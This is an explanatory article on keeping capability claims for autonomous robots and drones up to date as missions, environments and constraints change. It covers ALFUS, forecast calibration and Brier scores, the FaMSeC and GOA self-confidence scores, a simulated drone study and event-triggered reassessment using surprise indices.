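# Keeping Track of What an Autonomous System Can and Cannot Do as Its Mission Changes

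## Capability, mission context and constraints

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that pursues a goal through its own decisions, without continuous human control. Examples include delivery robots, survey drones, driverless taxis and software agents that do office work. Operators learn what such a system can do mostly from trials, in which engineers run it many times and record how often it succeeds. The result describes its performance under the conditions of those trials. If it later rains, a customer asks for faster service, a city closes a street or the manufacturer installs new software, somebody has to decide whether the result still applies.

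People often judge how well others will cope when conditions change. Someone who drives a van well in dry weather, for example, will probably manage in drizzle. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that such judgements do not transfer to machines, which succeed and fail in patterns unlike human ones and generally cannot report where their competence ends. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on this reporting problem. In its description of the programme, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning*, DARPA (2019) wrote that autonomous systems of the time could not give their human partners real-time feedback when a change in weather or lighting made their competence fluctuate, and that learning systems could not state how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

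### The parts of a capability claim

Nobody can check the sentence "the robot can deliver parcels", because it leaves open which robot, which parcels, where, how fast and how often. A capability claim is a statement that a given version of a system achieves a given outcome, under stated conditions and constraints, with a stated reliability. Here is an invented one for a robot that travels on pavements:

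> The robot, running software version 4.2, carries a parcel of up to 10 kg from the depot to an address 2 km away and leaves it undamaged on the doorstep. It does this on mapped pavements, in dry daylight between 0 and 30 °C, within 40 minutes, on one battery charge and without human help, in at least 95 per cent of runs.

The competency standard, meaning the minimum outcome an evaluator accepts as success, is the undamaged parcel on the doorstep. The deadline, the single charge and the absence of human help are constraints. Suppose that testers ran the robot 400 times under these conditions and counted 388 successes, or 97 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence limit would be slightly above 95 per cent, just enough to support a claim that the robot succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

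Now change one element and leave the rest alone.

| Element changed | New requirement | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 kg of bread instead of 10 kg of medicines | Still holds |
| Task | 15 kg, on a chassis built for 12 kg | False |
| System version | Software 4.3 | Untested |
| Conditions | Rain | Untested |
| Constraint | 20 minutes, at a top speed of 5 km/h | False: 2 km takes 24 minutes |
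| Constraint | 60 minutes | Holds, if the robot plans its route the same way |
| Standard | Handover to a named person | Untested |
| Reliability | 99 per cent | Almost certainly false |

A physical limit or simple arithmetic is enough to decide whether the robot can carry the heavy parcel or meet the short deadline, so neither needs a new trial. The existing trial is enough to reject a 99 per cent success rate, because a robot with that true rate would fail about 4 times in 400 runs, and would fail 12 or more times in only about one in a thousand such trials. But all 400 runs were dry, so they don't show how the robot handles wet pavements. It may do just as well in rain, or it may slide off a kerb. An operator gives up useful work by treating an untested capability as absent, but would be testing the robot on a customer's delivery by assuming it is present.

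Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a driverless doughnut truck that must reach its destination before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. They reason that a truck that can deliver doughnuts can very likely deliver bread or medical supplies under similar circumstances, since the cargo doesn't change the difficulty of the task. A late demand to save fuel, avoid potholes or keep strictly to the speed limit does change it if the designers had not allowed for one. Designers also build in assumptions about roads, sensors and computing power, too many to list or check. A broken assumption often changes the odds of success without deciding the result, since the gang's motorcycles may break down too.

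A simulation in the same work shows that a small change in context can invalidate a claim about capability. On a small road network, planning software that searched between six and ten moves ahead did about as well as a trusted reference planner. On a larger network, planners that searched seven and ten moves ahead fell far behind a reference that searched 25. Tests on the small network alone would have provided good evidence that the planners could match the reference, but this claim failed on the larger network.

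### Context, outcome and competency

Israelsen and colleagues define the terms needed to make such a claim. The *agent* is only the software, including its algorithms, models and data. The *context* comprises the constraints on the agent, its starting state and the state of the environment. It also includes the hardware, so an onboard computer overheating on a humid day counts as a change of context even though the code is the same. An *outcome* is a result of interest that the agent produces in that context. For the truck, it could be the delivery time, the number of interceptions, the number of damaged doughnuts or the truck's courtesy to other road users.

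A *competency standard* is the benchmark, or set of benchmarks, against which an evaluator compares the outcomes, such as an expected rate of successful deliveries or a tolerable number of police tickets. *Competency* is the set of skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from an agent that has to perform tasks to that standard. The evaluator can be a dispatcher, the owner of the bakery or a city official. Because these people want different things, the same truck on the same night may be competent for one but not for another.

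With $A$ for the agent, $C$ for the context, $O$ for the outcome, $\Sigma$ for the standard and $r$ for the reliability, a capability claim takes the form

$$P(O \text{ meets } \Sigma \mid A, C) \ge r.$$

Israelsen and colleagues also allow broader statements, such as that a truck can carry heavy loads in hot weather, which average over some of the variables. The average hides a dependence on how often each context occurs:

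$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{success} \mid c).$$

Suppose the pavement robot succeeds in 97 per cent of dry runs and 60 per cent of wet ones. Its overall success rate is 93.3 per cent in a season when one day in ten is wet and 78.5 per cent in a season when half the days are wet, although neither the robot nor its performance in any given weather has changed.

Norton, Admoni and colleagues give a similar definition from robotics in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*. They define a robot's proficiency by the probability and extent of its success, within a time limit, across a set of environmental variations and relative to the standards of the context. But they count the sensors, motors and onboard computer as part of the robot, so they would treat a worn wheel as a change in the robot, while Israelsen and colleagues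 would treat it as a change in the context. The operator needs to record the wear under either definition.

### The ALFUS framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made an earlier attempt to tie capability to its setting, bringing together military and civilian users of unmanned vehicles from 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents what the group had agreed after 17 workshops. The group began with "levels of autonomy" but later renamed its central concept *contextual autonomous capability*. A washing machine illustrates the reason, since it needs no human help during a wash cycle but nobody would call it highly autonomous.

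ALFUS describes a system along three axes. Mission complexity includes time limits, required precision, collaboration, rules of engagement and adversaries. Environmental complexity covers terrain, light, weather, obstacles and radio interference. Human independence rises with the share of sensing, planning, deciding and acting that the machine does itself. Evaluators can measure it, for instance, by the fraction of mission time in which an operator has to intervene.

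One proposed measure of the environment's difficulty divides the number of moves available to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. The ratio is 1 in the middle of a flat, empty field, where every move is acceptable, and infinite where no move is. The working group recognized that this ratio was not enough, because crossing a bridge barely wider than the robot's wheels can be hard even if every available move is correct. Difficulty therefore also depends on the machine. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that would stop a small one, but may be too wide for a bridge that the small one can cross.

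Evaluators combine the individual measures into a score for each axis, normally by a weighted average. Huang and colleagues considered a single overall index but judged it probably too simple. In their example, scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence give the same total as scores of 7, 2 and 6, though the second machine could be unable to operate in terrain that the first one handles. Averaging can also be misleading within an axis. Poor perception may rule out a complex mission however good the tactics are, and they suggest using the lower score in that case.

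Reliability is the larger gap for anyone who wants to keep a capability claim up to date. Unless the mission goals specify a success rate, a robot that completes its mission nine times in ten can receive the same three scores as one that completes it half the time. The working group discussed performance as a possible "hidden" fourth axis but left the question open. It also did not settle how to treat the difference between a system's nominal level and its current level, which changes during the mission. According to NIST's entry for Huang (2004), *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*, the group later became a subcommittee of the Society of Automotive Engineers.

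### Four sources of change

Drift is a change in a system or its surroundings that makes earlier evidence about the system less applicable. It can start in four places.

The system changes when engineers install new software or replace a camera, when a battery ages, or when a planner gets less computing time than it had in the trials. The environment changes with weather, light and traffic. Huang and colleagues mention clay soil, which a light vehicle may cross easily until hard rain makes simple manoeuvres nearly impossible. Other actors are also part of the environment. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang either to give up a chase after a fixed number of steps or to lie in wait at spots that are hard to escape. The truck's model of the gang would then be wrong, even though the road network looks the same.

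The objective changes when the robot has to bring back a signature as well as deliver a parcel. The constraints change when the deadline moves or the city bans robots from a crossing. One change often causes another. A ban on the short route makes the trip longer, which may take more charge than the battery holds.

Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. A new objective or constraint normally arrives as a dated instruction, so an operator can reconsider the claim the same day. The operator can identify a software update by its version number if the supplier announces it. Wear and changes in the weather or in other people's habits come without notice, so to detect them the operator needs a sensor, an inspection or a record of results that someone reads. Developers of driverless cars address part of this problem by specifying in advance the conditions in which a car may operate,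 known as its operational design domain.

### Before, during and after the task

An evaluator can assess a system before, during or after a task. The system can also assess itself, which is called self-assessment. Before the task, the assessment is a forecast that the dispatcher of the doughnut truck uses to decide whether to send it. During the task, if a road closes, the dispatcher may need a new estimate while the truck can still turn around. After the task, the record of what happened helps determine whether the truck needs new software or hardware.

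The available evidence also differs before and during a task. A forecast before departure has to come from past runs or from rollouts, which are simulated runs of the task. Once the task is under way, the robot can compare its actual progress with the predicted progress. Norton and colleagues list measures for this stage, such as the share of subtasks completed and the number of repeated attempts. They also propose measuring the time between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself. This time matters because a correct warning has little value if it comes half a second before the robot tips over.

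Assessment after the task has the firmest evidence, but that evidence can be hard to interpret. A robot that performed poorly may lack the ability, or it may have met circumstances outside its control. Norton and colleagues advise that it consider both possibilities before revising its estimate of its own ability. The operator therefore has to record the conditions of each run alongside the result, rather than only counting failures.

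*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, classifies self-assessment techniques as test-based, learning-based or knowledge-based. Israelsen and colleagues explain that test-based techniques use statistical tests to compare a system's predictions with results, learning-based techniques learn a model of the system's competence, and knowledge-based techniques reason from facts that experts have entered. Their own five-factor framework is mainly test-based.

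### How to score a forecast

A machine's self-assessment may be inaccurate because, as Israelsen and colleagues warn, its perceived competency can differ from its actual competency. To check the self-assessment, somebody has to collect the machine's forecasts and compare them with outcomes.

Suppose the pavement robot makes ten deliveries on a harder route across a park, five on firm ground and five on wet clay. Before each trip, three forecasting programs each estimate the probability that it will succeed. All the numbers are invented.

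| Delivery | Ground | Outcome | Ground-based forecast | Constant forecast | Overconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm | Success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Firm | Success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Firm | Failure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Firm | Success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Firm | Success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 6 | Wet | Failure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 7 | Wet | Success | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
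| 8 | Wet | Failure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 9 | Wet | Failure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 10 | Wet | Success | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The ground-based forecasts are perfectly calibrated here because four in five deliveries succeeded when the program gave 0.8, and two in five succeeded when it gave 0.4. The constant forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, since the program gave 0.6 every time and six in ten deliveries succeeded. The overconfident program is poorly calibrated because it gave an average of 0.945 when only six in ten deliveries succeeded.

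*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 success-failure pairs. Under the ground-based forecasts, the success ranks higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and ranks lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The constant forecasts tie in every pair and get 0.5, the value for chance. The overconfident forecasts also get 0.71, because they rank the deliveries in the same order as the ground-based forecasts and AUROC depends only on that order.

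The *Brier score* takes account of both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Zero is the best possible value. The ground-based forecasts score 0.20, the constant ones 0.24 and the overconfident ones 0.34. When a program uses only a few distinct values, as these do, the score splits exactly into three terms. Let $n_k$ be the number of times the program gives the value $p_k$, $\bar o_k$ the success rate on those occasions and $\bar o$ the overall rate:

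$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

The base uncertainty is 0.24 for all three programs. The ground-based and constant programs have no miscalibration. Separating easy trips from hard ones improves the ground-based program's score by 0.04, while the constant program gets no such improvement. The overconfident program's score improves by the same 0.04 but worsens by 0.143 because of its exaggeration.

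Suppose an operator sends the robot only when the forecast is at least 0.7. With the ground-based program, she sends it on five trips, and four succeed. The constant program gives every trip the same forecast, so any threshold accepts either all the trips or none. Norton and colleagues recommend plotting this trade-off as accuracy on accepted tasks against the share of tasks rejected. The overconfident program would accept all ten trips at 0.7, but raising the threshold to 0.95 would select the same five trips as the ground-based program. A program that ranks trips well but is poorly calibrated is therefore often easier to fix than one that ranks them poorly, as long as someone has enough outcomes to correct the scale.

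Ten outcomes are far too few for that in practice. A robot with a true success rate of 60 per cent would get at least four successes in five attempts about a third of the time, so the table cannot establish that 0.8 is the right forecast for firm ground. As Israelsen and colleagues point out, the Brier score measures how well the forecasts match the outcomes, not how well the robot performs, so a robot that fails every time and predicts each failure with certainty gets a perfect score of zero.

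A program can also lose its calibration when the mix of missions changes. If it rains and every delivery has to cross wet clay, 40 per cent succeed. The constant program still forecasts 0.6, which is now 20 percentage points too high, though neither the program nor the robot has changed. The ground-based program forecasts 0.4 and remains calibrated, but its AUROC drops to 0.5 because it now gives every trip the same forecast.

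## A small drone that forecasts its mission before take-off

Someone about to launch a small reconnaissance drone over unfamiliar ground in strong wind has few comparable flights from which to judge its chances. The operator of a pavement robot can count successes over a few hundred deliveries. An alternative for the drone is to simulate the mission many times and treat the results as a forecast. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, did this for a simulated fixed-wing drone in calm air and in wind. They chose small drones partly because the operators get little training. Soldiers learn to operate the Raven, a portable reconnaissance drone, in ten days, and may know little about how it copes with bad weather.

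### The five factors of FaMSeC

The drone's forecasts use one part of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), the five-factor framework that Israelsen and colleagues present with their definitions of agent, context and standard. Machine self-confidence is a set of statistics that indicate how well a system's abilities match a task. Software computes them from the system's own models, plans and simulated runs.

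FaMSeC mainly addresses planners that treat a task as a Markov decision process. Such a model lists the states the machine can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A solver then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that collects as much reward as possible on average. A mission can go wrong because the designers misdescribed the task, the model is inaccurate, the solver ran out of time, or the task is hard even for a perfect planner, and FaMSeC scores each of these problems separately.

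| Factor | Question | State of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Do the likely results meet the evaluator's standard? | Detailed method, with simulations |
| Solver quality | Are the planner's approximations good enough for this task? | Detailed method, with simulations |
| Model quality | Do the model's predictions match what happens? | Partial: statistical tests exist for some kinds of model |
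| Alignment with user intent | Does the formal task match what the user wants? | Proposals |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks imply? | Proposals |

To score solver quality, Israelsen and colleagues compare the rewards a fast planner collects with those of a slower planner that they trust. Running the slower planner on every new task would lose the time the fast one saves, so they had it solve 341 randomly generated road networks in advance and trained neural networks to predict its results on others. A score of 1 means that the two planners do equally well, a score near 0 means that the fast planner does much worse, and a score near 2 means that it does much better.

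The other factors are harder to compute. Testing model quality requires records of what happened when the machine did the task, so the test cannot be run for the doughnut truck before its first delivery on a new road network. To assess alignment, an evaluator has to know whether the model includes everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for determining this. Past experience could include what other companies' trucks have learned about the motorcycle gang, but the framework does not yet have a worked-out way to use past experience.

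An operator who sees only one score can misread it. In one simulation, Israelsen and colleagues stopped a solver before it had finished computing a policy. The truck then did badly in every run and got the lowest possible outcome score, although a finished policy did well on the same road network. The score correctly predicted that the truck would fail with that policy, but the remedy was more computing time rather than an easier route. Conlon and colleagues computed only outcome assessment for their drone, so an operator cannot tell from a low score whether the problem is the mission or the planner.

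### From simulated flights to a score

An early version of outcome assessment scored the total reward that the planner collected in each simulated run. This suits the engineer who wrote the reward function, but an operator who wants three targets visited and half the battery left doesn't know what total reward corresponds to that result. The total also doesn't show whether a poor run missed targets or wasted power. Conlon and colleagues instead use generalized outcome assessment (GOA), which assesses outcomes that the operator can name.

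1. The software simulates the mission many times and records an outcome, such as the number of targets visited.
2. It sorts the results into numbered classes, with higher numbers for better results. Three targets rank above two. For arrival times the numbering runs backwards, because earlier is better.
3. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable class, $z^*$, which serves as the competency standard.
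4. The software weighs the runs that met the standard against the runs that missed it.

If $P(z)$ is the share of simulated runs that end in class $z$, the last step is

$$U=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z),\qquad L=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z),\qquad \text{GOA}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

$U$ measures how far the successful runs exceed the standard, and $L$ measures how far the failed runs fall short of it. The extra 1 in $U$ gives a run that exactly meets the standard a weight of 1, the same as a run that misses by one class. Without it, a run that exactly meets the standard would have no weight. Conlon and colleagues write the score as a logistic function of the logarithm of $U/L$, which simplifies to the fraction above.

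Suppose that 80 per cent of the simulated flights visit three targets, 20 per cent visit none, and the operator requires three. Each successful flight has a weight of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so $U$ is 0.8. Each failed flight is three targets short, so $L$ is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The score is therefore

$$\text{GOA}=\frac{0.8-0.6}{0.8+0.6}\approx 0.14.$$

GOA runs from −1, when every simulated run misses the standard, to 1, when every run meets it. Few operators would know how to interpret a score of 0.14, so Conlon and colleagues propose showing them a verbal label. Scores above 0.5 are "very good", those between 0.2 and 0.5 are "good", those near zero are "fair", those below −0.5 are "very bad", and those between "fair" and "very bad" are "bad". They explain "fair" as meaning that success and failure are equally likely, but the drone in the example would get that label even though it succeeds in four flights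 out of five.

### Why GOA is not a probability

The mismatch arises because GOA depends on the size of each success or failure as well as on how often it occurs. Here are four invented forecasts for an operator who requires three targets:

| Simulated results | Chance of at least three targets | $U$ | $L$ | GOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% visit three, 20% visit two | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 80% visit three, 20% visit none | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
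| 80% visit six, 20% visit none | 80% | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 30% visit six, 70% visit two | 30% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.26 |

The top three forecasts have the same chance of success but get scores from "fair" to "very good". The drone in the bottom row fails seven times in ten but still gets a "good", because its successes are large and its failures are near misses.

Israelsen and colleagues defend this by comparing self-confidence to safety margins in engineering, where a designer wants to know how far a bridge's strength exceeds its load as well as whether it holds. A mission that is likely to succeed may be likely to succeed only barely. An operator could also reasonably prefer a drone that sometimes visits two targets to one that sometimes visits none, but the probability of visiting three doesn't distinguish them. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a moderately positive score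 can come from likely small gains with an unlikely large loss, or from likely small losses with an unlikely large gain, even though these are very different missions for an operator to approve.

When partial success has no value and the operator recognizes only failure and success, the formula reduces to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance of success. Anyone can then easily convert the score back into a probability. For example, a score of 0.6 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues recommend a related measure, the odds of meeting the standard, for tasks of this kind.

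The choice of classes also affects the score. Suppose that 80 per cent of flights end with 45 per cent of the battery left and 20 per cent end with 5 per cent, and that the operator requires at least 40 per cent. For these flights, GOA is −0.19 with one class for each percentage point, 0 with classes ten points wide, and 0.60 with only two classes (below 40 per cent, and 40 per cent or above). Two GOA scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same classes, and an operator who sees only the label cannot check this.

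Another approach is to report the probability of success itself. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, give the example of an aircraft that reports 80 per cent confidence in reaching a location within ten minutes. They trained a neural network to predict how a system moves in response to random actions. From a single observation of the starting state, the network can generate many possible runs under any policy, and the share of runs that succeed is the forecast. The runs must vary, because a network that always predicts the single most likely course of events can only forecast success or failure, not a probability. They tested the idea on two standard simulated control problems, CartPole and Pusher.

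Software that has simulated the runs for GOA can also calculate a probability from the same runs. It could display both, for example "80 per cent chance of three targets; the other flights visit none". The probability would also provide the statement of reliability that a capability claim requires and that GOA omits.

### The 2025 drone study

Conlon and colleagues modelled a 2.6 kg drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. They simulated 40,000 one-minute flights in which the drone's controls moved at random. They then trained a neural network on these flights to predict the aircraft's next ten seconds from its motion, the wind, the battery level, the air temperature and the payload.

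The planner used the trained network as its model of the world. Every second, it generated possible sequences of control movements, predicted where each would lead, and picked the one with the highest reward. The reward function favoured reaching targets, saving battery power and staying off the ground. The drone carried out only the first movement of the chosen sequence before the planner started again with new observations.

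The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six fixed targets as it could, and passing within 25 metres of a target counted as a visit. Conlon and colleagues simulated 25 flights in still air and 25 in a wind of 7.07 m/s (about 25 km/h). Each flight started from the same place, but with a random orientation and speed.

| Outcome | Calm, mean (standard deviation) | Wind of 7.07 m/s, mean (standard deviation) |
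|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

In calm air, the drone turned either left or right and flew fairly directly past the three targets on that side. In the wind, its paths wandered and it used more power to hold its course. The average arrival time hardly changed, because the wind sometimes carried the drone to its first target early and sometimes delayed it until the last seconds of the mission. The drone reached between zero and four targets in the wind, with an average of 2.5, compared with an average of 3 in calm air. An operator who compared only the averages would not see that the drone reached no targets on some flights.

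### One drone, several questions

Conlon and colleagues imagine a supervisor who uses the software to check several requirements before launch. The software rates the drone "very good" for finishing with at least 40 per cent of its battery in calm air, but "very bad" in wind. For reaching a target within 20 seconds, the rating is "very good" in both conditions. A requirement of four or more targets is rated "very bad" in both, but when the supervisor lowers it to three, the ratings become "very good" in calm air and "fair" in wind. Only the requirement changes between these checks, while the drone and the set of simulated flights stay the same.

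The battery answers imply more certainty than the results support. If the battery levels followed a bell curve with the reported mean and spread, about 70 per cent of the calm flights and about 29 per cent of the windy ones would end with at least 40 per cent battery. These estimates are rough because 25 results need not follow such a curve, but they give GOA scores of about 0.6 and −0.6, which match the reported labels. Conlon and colleagues define "very good" as high certainty of success and "very bad" as high certainty of failure. A supervisor who relied on those definitions would be surprised if three in ten calm flights ended with less than 40 per cent battery.

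The score for the targets falls as the requirement rises. In an invented example of 25 windy flights, one flight visits no target, three visit one, eight visit two, ten visit three and three visit four. These results have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, close to the reported values.

| Targets required | Windy flights that succeed | GOA in wind | GOA if every calm flight visits three |
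|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 25 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 of 25 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 of 25 | −0.03 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 of 25 | −0.86 | −1 |

In calm air the score drops from 1 to −1 in a single step, and in wind it declines gradually. At four targets the drone scores slightly higher in wind than in calm air, as it did in the study, because a few of its flights in wind visit a fourth target. Both scores are still labelled "very bad". A supervisor could conclude that wind makes no difference or a great deal of difference, depending on whether they asked only about four targets or only about three. It is safer to look at the scores for every possible requirement than for just one.

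Conlon and colleagues give a score of 1.0 for any arrival deadline later than 20 seconds, in both winds. The formula yields exactly 1 only if no simulated flight misses the deadline, yet they also describe windy flights that reach their first target near the end of the minute. Perhaps they rounded the score. The time scale also stops at 60 seconds, so it has no separate class for a flight that never reaches a target.

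### How far to trust the forecasts

DARPA partly funded both the drone study and the wider work on FaMSeC. Israelsen and colleagues report that DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked research teams to specify measures for validating a system's self-assessment. These included coverage (whether the assessment captures everything that influences competency), correctness (whether it gets the effect of each influence right), fidelity (how accurate the predicted competency levels are) and reliability (whether the system keeps to the level it has stated).

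Fidelity is the largest gap in the drone study, which compares the calm forecast with the windy one but compares neither with later flights. Conlon and colleagues call it expected and obvious that the drone does better in calm air. The study therefore shows that the score moves in the right direction when the wind rises, but not that a drone forecast to visit three targets would visit three. Testing that would require flying more missions and computing, for example, a Brier score from the forecast probabilities. According to Israelsen and colleagues, earlier work, including the study by Acharya and colleagues and a simpler drone mission with a single target, showed how to use Brier scores this way.

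Real flights would be a stronger test, because the forecast and a simulated mission can have the same errors. If Gazebo underestimates how much thrust the drone needs in a headwind, every simulated flight will finish with too much battery power, and checking the forecast against more simulated flights won't reveal the mistake. Conlon and colleagues leave human-supervised tests on real aircraft to future work.

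The study also covered a narrow range of conditions. The wind had the same speed and direction everywhere for the whole minute, so there were no gusts and no shelter behind a hill. The air was always at 15 °C and the drone carried no payload. The spread in the results therefore came mainly from the random starting conditions and the planner's random search, and an operator facing gusty weather should expect a wider spread. The study tested only two wind speeds, so if the drone can still visit three targets at 4 m/s but not at 6 m/s, the results cannot show at what wind speed this changes.

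A Raven can fly for more than an hour, but Conlon and colleagues limited the mission to 60 seconds to keep the training manageable. They adjusted the simulated battery so that full thrust would empty it in about that time. The battery figures of 52 and 27 per cent therefore illustrate the effect of wind on this model, but are a poor guide to how much charge a real drone would have left.

Twenty-five flights is also a small sample. Even if all 25 calm flights visited three targets, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence limit on the success rate would be about 89 per cent. A drone that fails on average once in 20 flights would get through 25 simulated flights without a failure more than a quarter of the time, and would receive the highest possible score. One unusual flight can also strongly affect a result. If 24 flights reached the first target after about 14 seconds and one took 55 seconds,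 the standard deviation would be 8 seconds, the same as the reported value for the windy flights.

Two operators who run the same software on the same mission could receive different labels by chance. In the worked example, if the true chance of visiting no target is 20 per cent, a batch of 25 flights contains five such failures on average, and about four batches out of five contain between three and seven. Three failures give a GOA of 0.42, labelled "good", and seven give −0.08, labelled "fair".

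More runs would reduce this noise but take longer. Simulating 25 flights on a laptop took 46.7 seconds on average, while calculating the score took about half a millisecond. If the time grows in proportion to the number of flights, 400 flights would take about 12 minutes, which may be acceptable before take-off. More runs would not correct errors in the simulator.

### When the forecast goes out of date

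The forecast applies to particular wind conditions, which an operator can compare with the latest weather report until launch. Conlon and colleagues point out that after launch, a change in the weather, an additional task or another aircraft in the area can invalidate the forecast.

Other work in the DARPA programme focused on detecting unfamiliar conditions. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* describes MindfuL, software that the defence company BAE Systems delivered to DARPA. During training, MindfuL records the conditions a machine-learning system encounters and how well the system performs in them. It groups features of the surroundings into topics such as "dark" or "rain". In operation, it compares new sensor data with these records and alerts the operator if the difference is statistically significant.

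MindfuL needs only sensor data during operation, so it can respond while the machine is working. A faulty camera may also set off its alarm, because the images no longer resemble the training data. However, it estimates performance from past cases, and there are few of these for an unfamiliar situation. GOA can forecast a mission that nobody has flown if the simulator represents the new conditions. The account of MindfuL comes from BAE Systems, whose tests at that stage concentrated on classifying images and identifying objects. Avionics International gives no figures for how often the alarms were right.

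A small aircraft has little time to act on an alarm. If the wind rises ten seconds into the 60-second mission and the software starts another 25 simulations, they finish about three seconds before the mission ends. Conlon and colleagues mention research on reusing earlier simulated runs to save time, but a change in the wind may make those runs useless. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) propose recomputing a forecast only when observations depart from predictions. This suits ground robots, which can stop while the software works, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

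## Ground robots and arms that revise their forecasts during a task

A ground robot that stopped every few seconds to make a new forecast would get little done, so it needs a quick test of whether the old one still applies. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) compare the robot's measured position with the position its simulator predicted, and run a new forecast only when the two disagree. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) instead test the assumptions that programmers built into the robot's algorithms, for example that the camera image has little noise or that obstacles don't move.

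### Measuring surprise

Event-triggered generalized outcome assessment (ET-GOA) adds a monitor to GOA, the score that rates simulated runs against the operator's standard. Before departure, the software simulates the task several times, reports a GOA score and stores the predicted state of the robot for each moment of the trip. Once the robot is moving, the software repeats these steps:

1. It measures the robot's current state and looks up the stored prediction for that moment.
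2. For each monitored quantity, it computes how unusual the measurement is under the prediction. The lowest of these values is the *model quality assessment* (MQA).
3. If the MQA is below a threshold $\delta$, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new GOA score.
4. Otherwise the old forecast stands.

The measure of unusualness is the *surprise index*, the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. If the prediction is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an observation $o$ has the index

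$$SI(o)=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{|o-\mu|}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot will be 10 metres down a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index, which is a two-sided p-value, is 1 if the robot is exactly there, 0.32 if it is at 9 metres and 0.05 if it is at 8 metres.

Because the MQA equals the lowest index, one odd measurement is enough to trigger a new forecast. A robot that is on schedule but has drifted 2 metres sideways also triggers one. The index is the same whether a robot is 2 metres ahead of schedule or 2 metres behind, so a low MQA means only that something differs from the prediction, and the new forecast has to determine whether the difference helps or hurts.

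### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold misses small changes, and a high one causes needless forecasts. In this invented example, a robot is expected to drive at 0.5 m/s, its predicted position has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the software checks once a second. The robot drives onto wet clay and slows to 0.25 m/s, so it falls 25 centimetres further behind every second. After crossing a patch 1.5 metres long, it is 1.5 metres behind and returns to normal speed.

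| Threshold $\delta$ | Gap that triggers a forecast | Long patch of clay | Patch of 1.5 m | Needless triggers in 60 checks on firm ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.58 m | Detected after 11 s | Missed | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 m | Detected after 8 s | Missed | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 m | Detected after 5 s | Detected after 5 s | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 m | Detected after 3 s | Detected after 3 s | 30 |

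The last column follows from the definition. If the predicted spread is exactly right, the index of a single quantity falls below $\delta$ in a fraction $\delta$ of checks, even when nothing has changed. At a threshold of 0.05, checking three independent quantities instead of one raises the expected number of needless triggers from 3 to between 8 and 9. The detection times do not include the robot's ordinary random variation.

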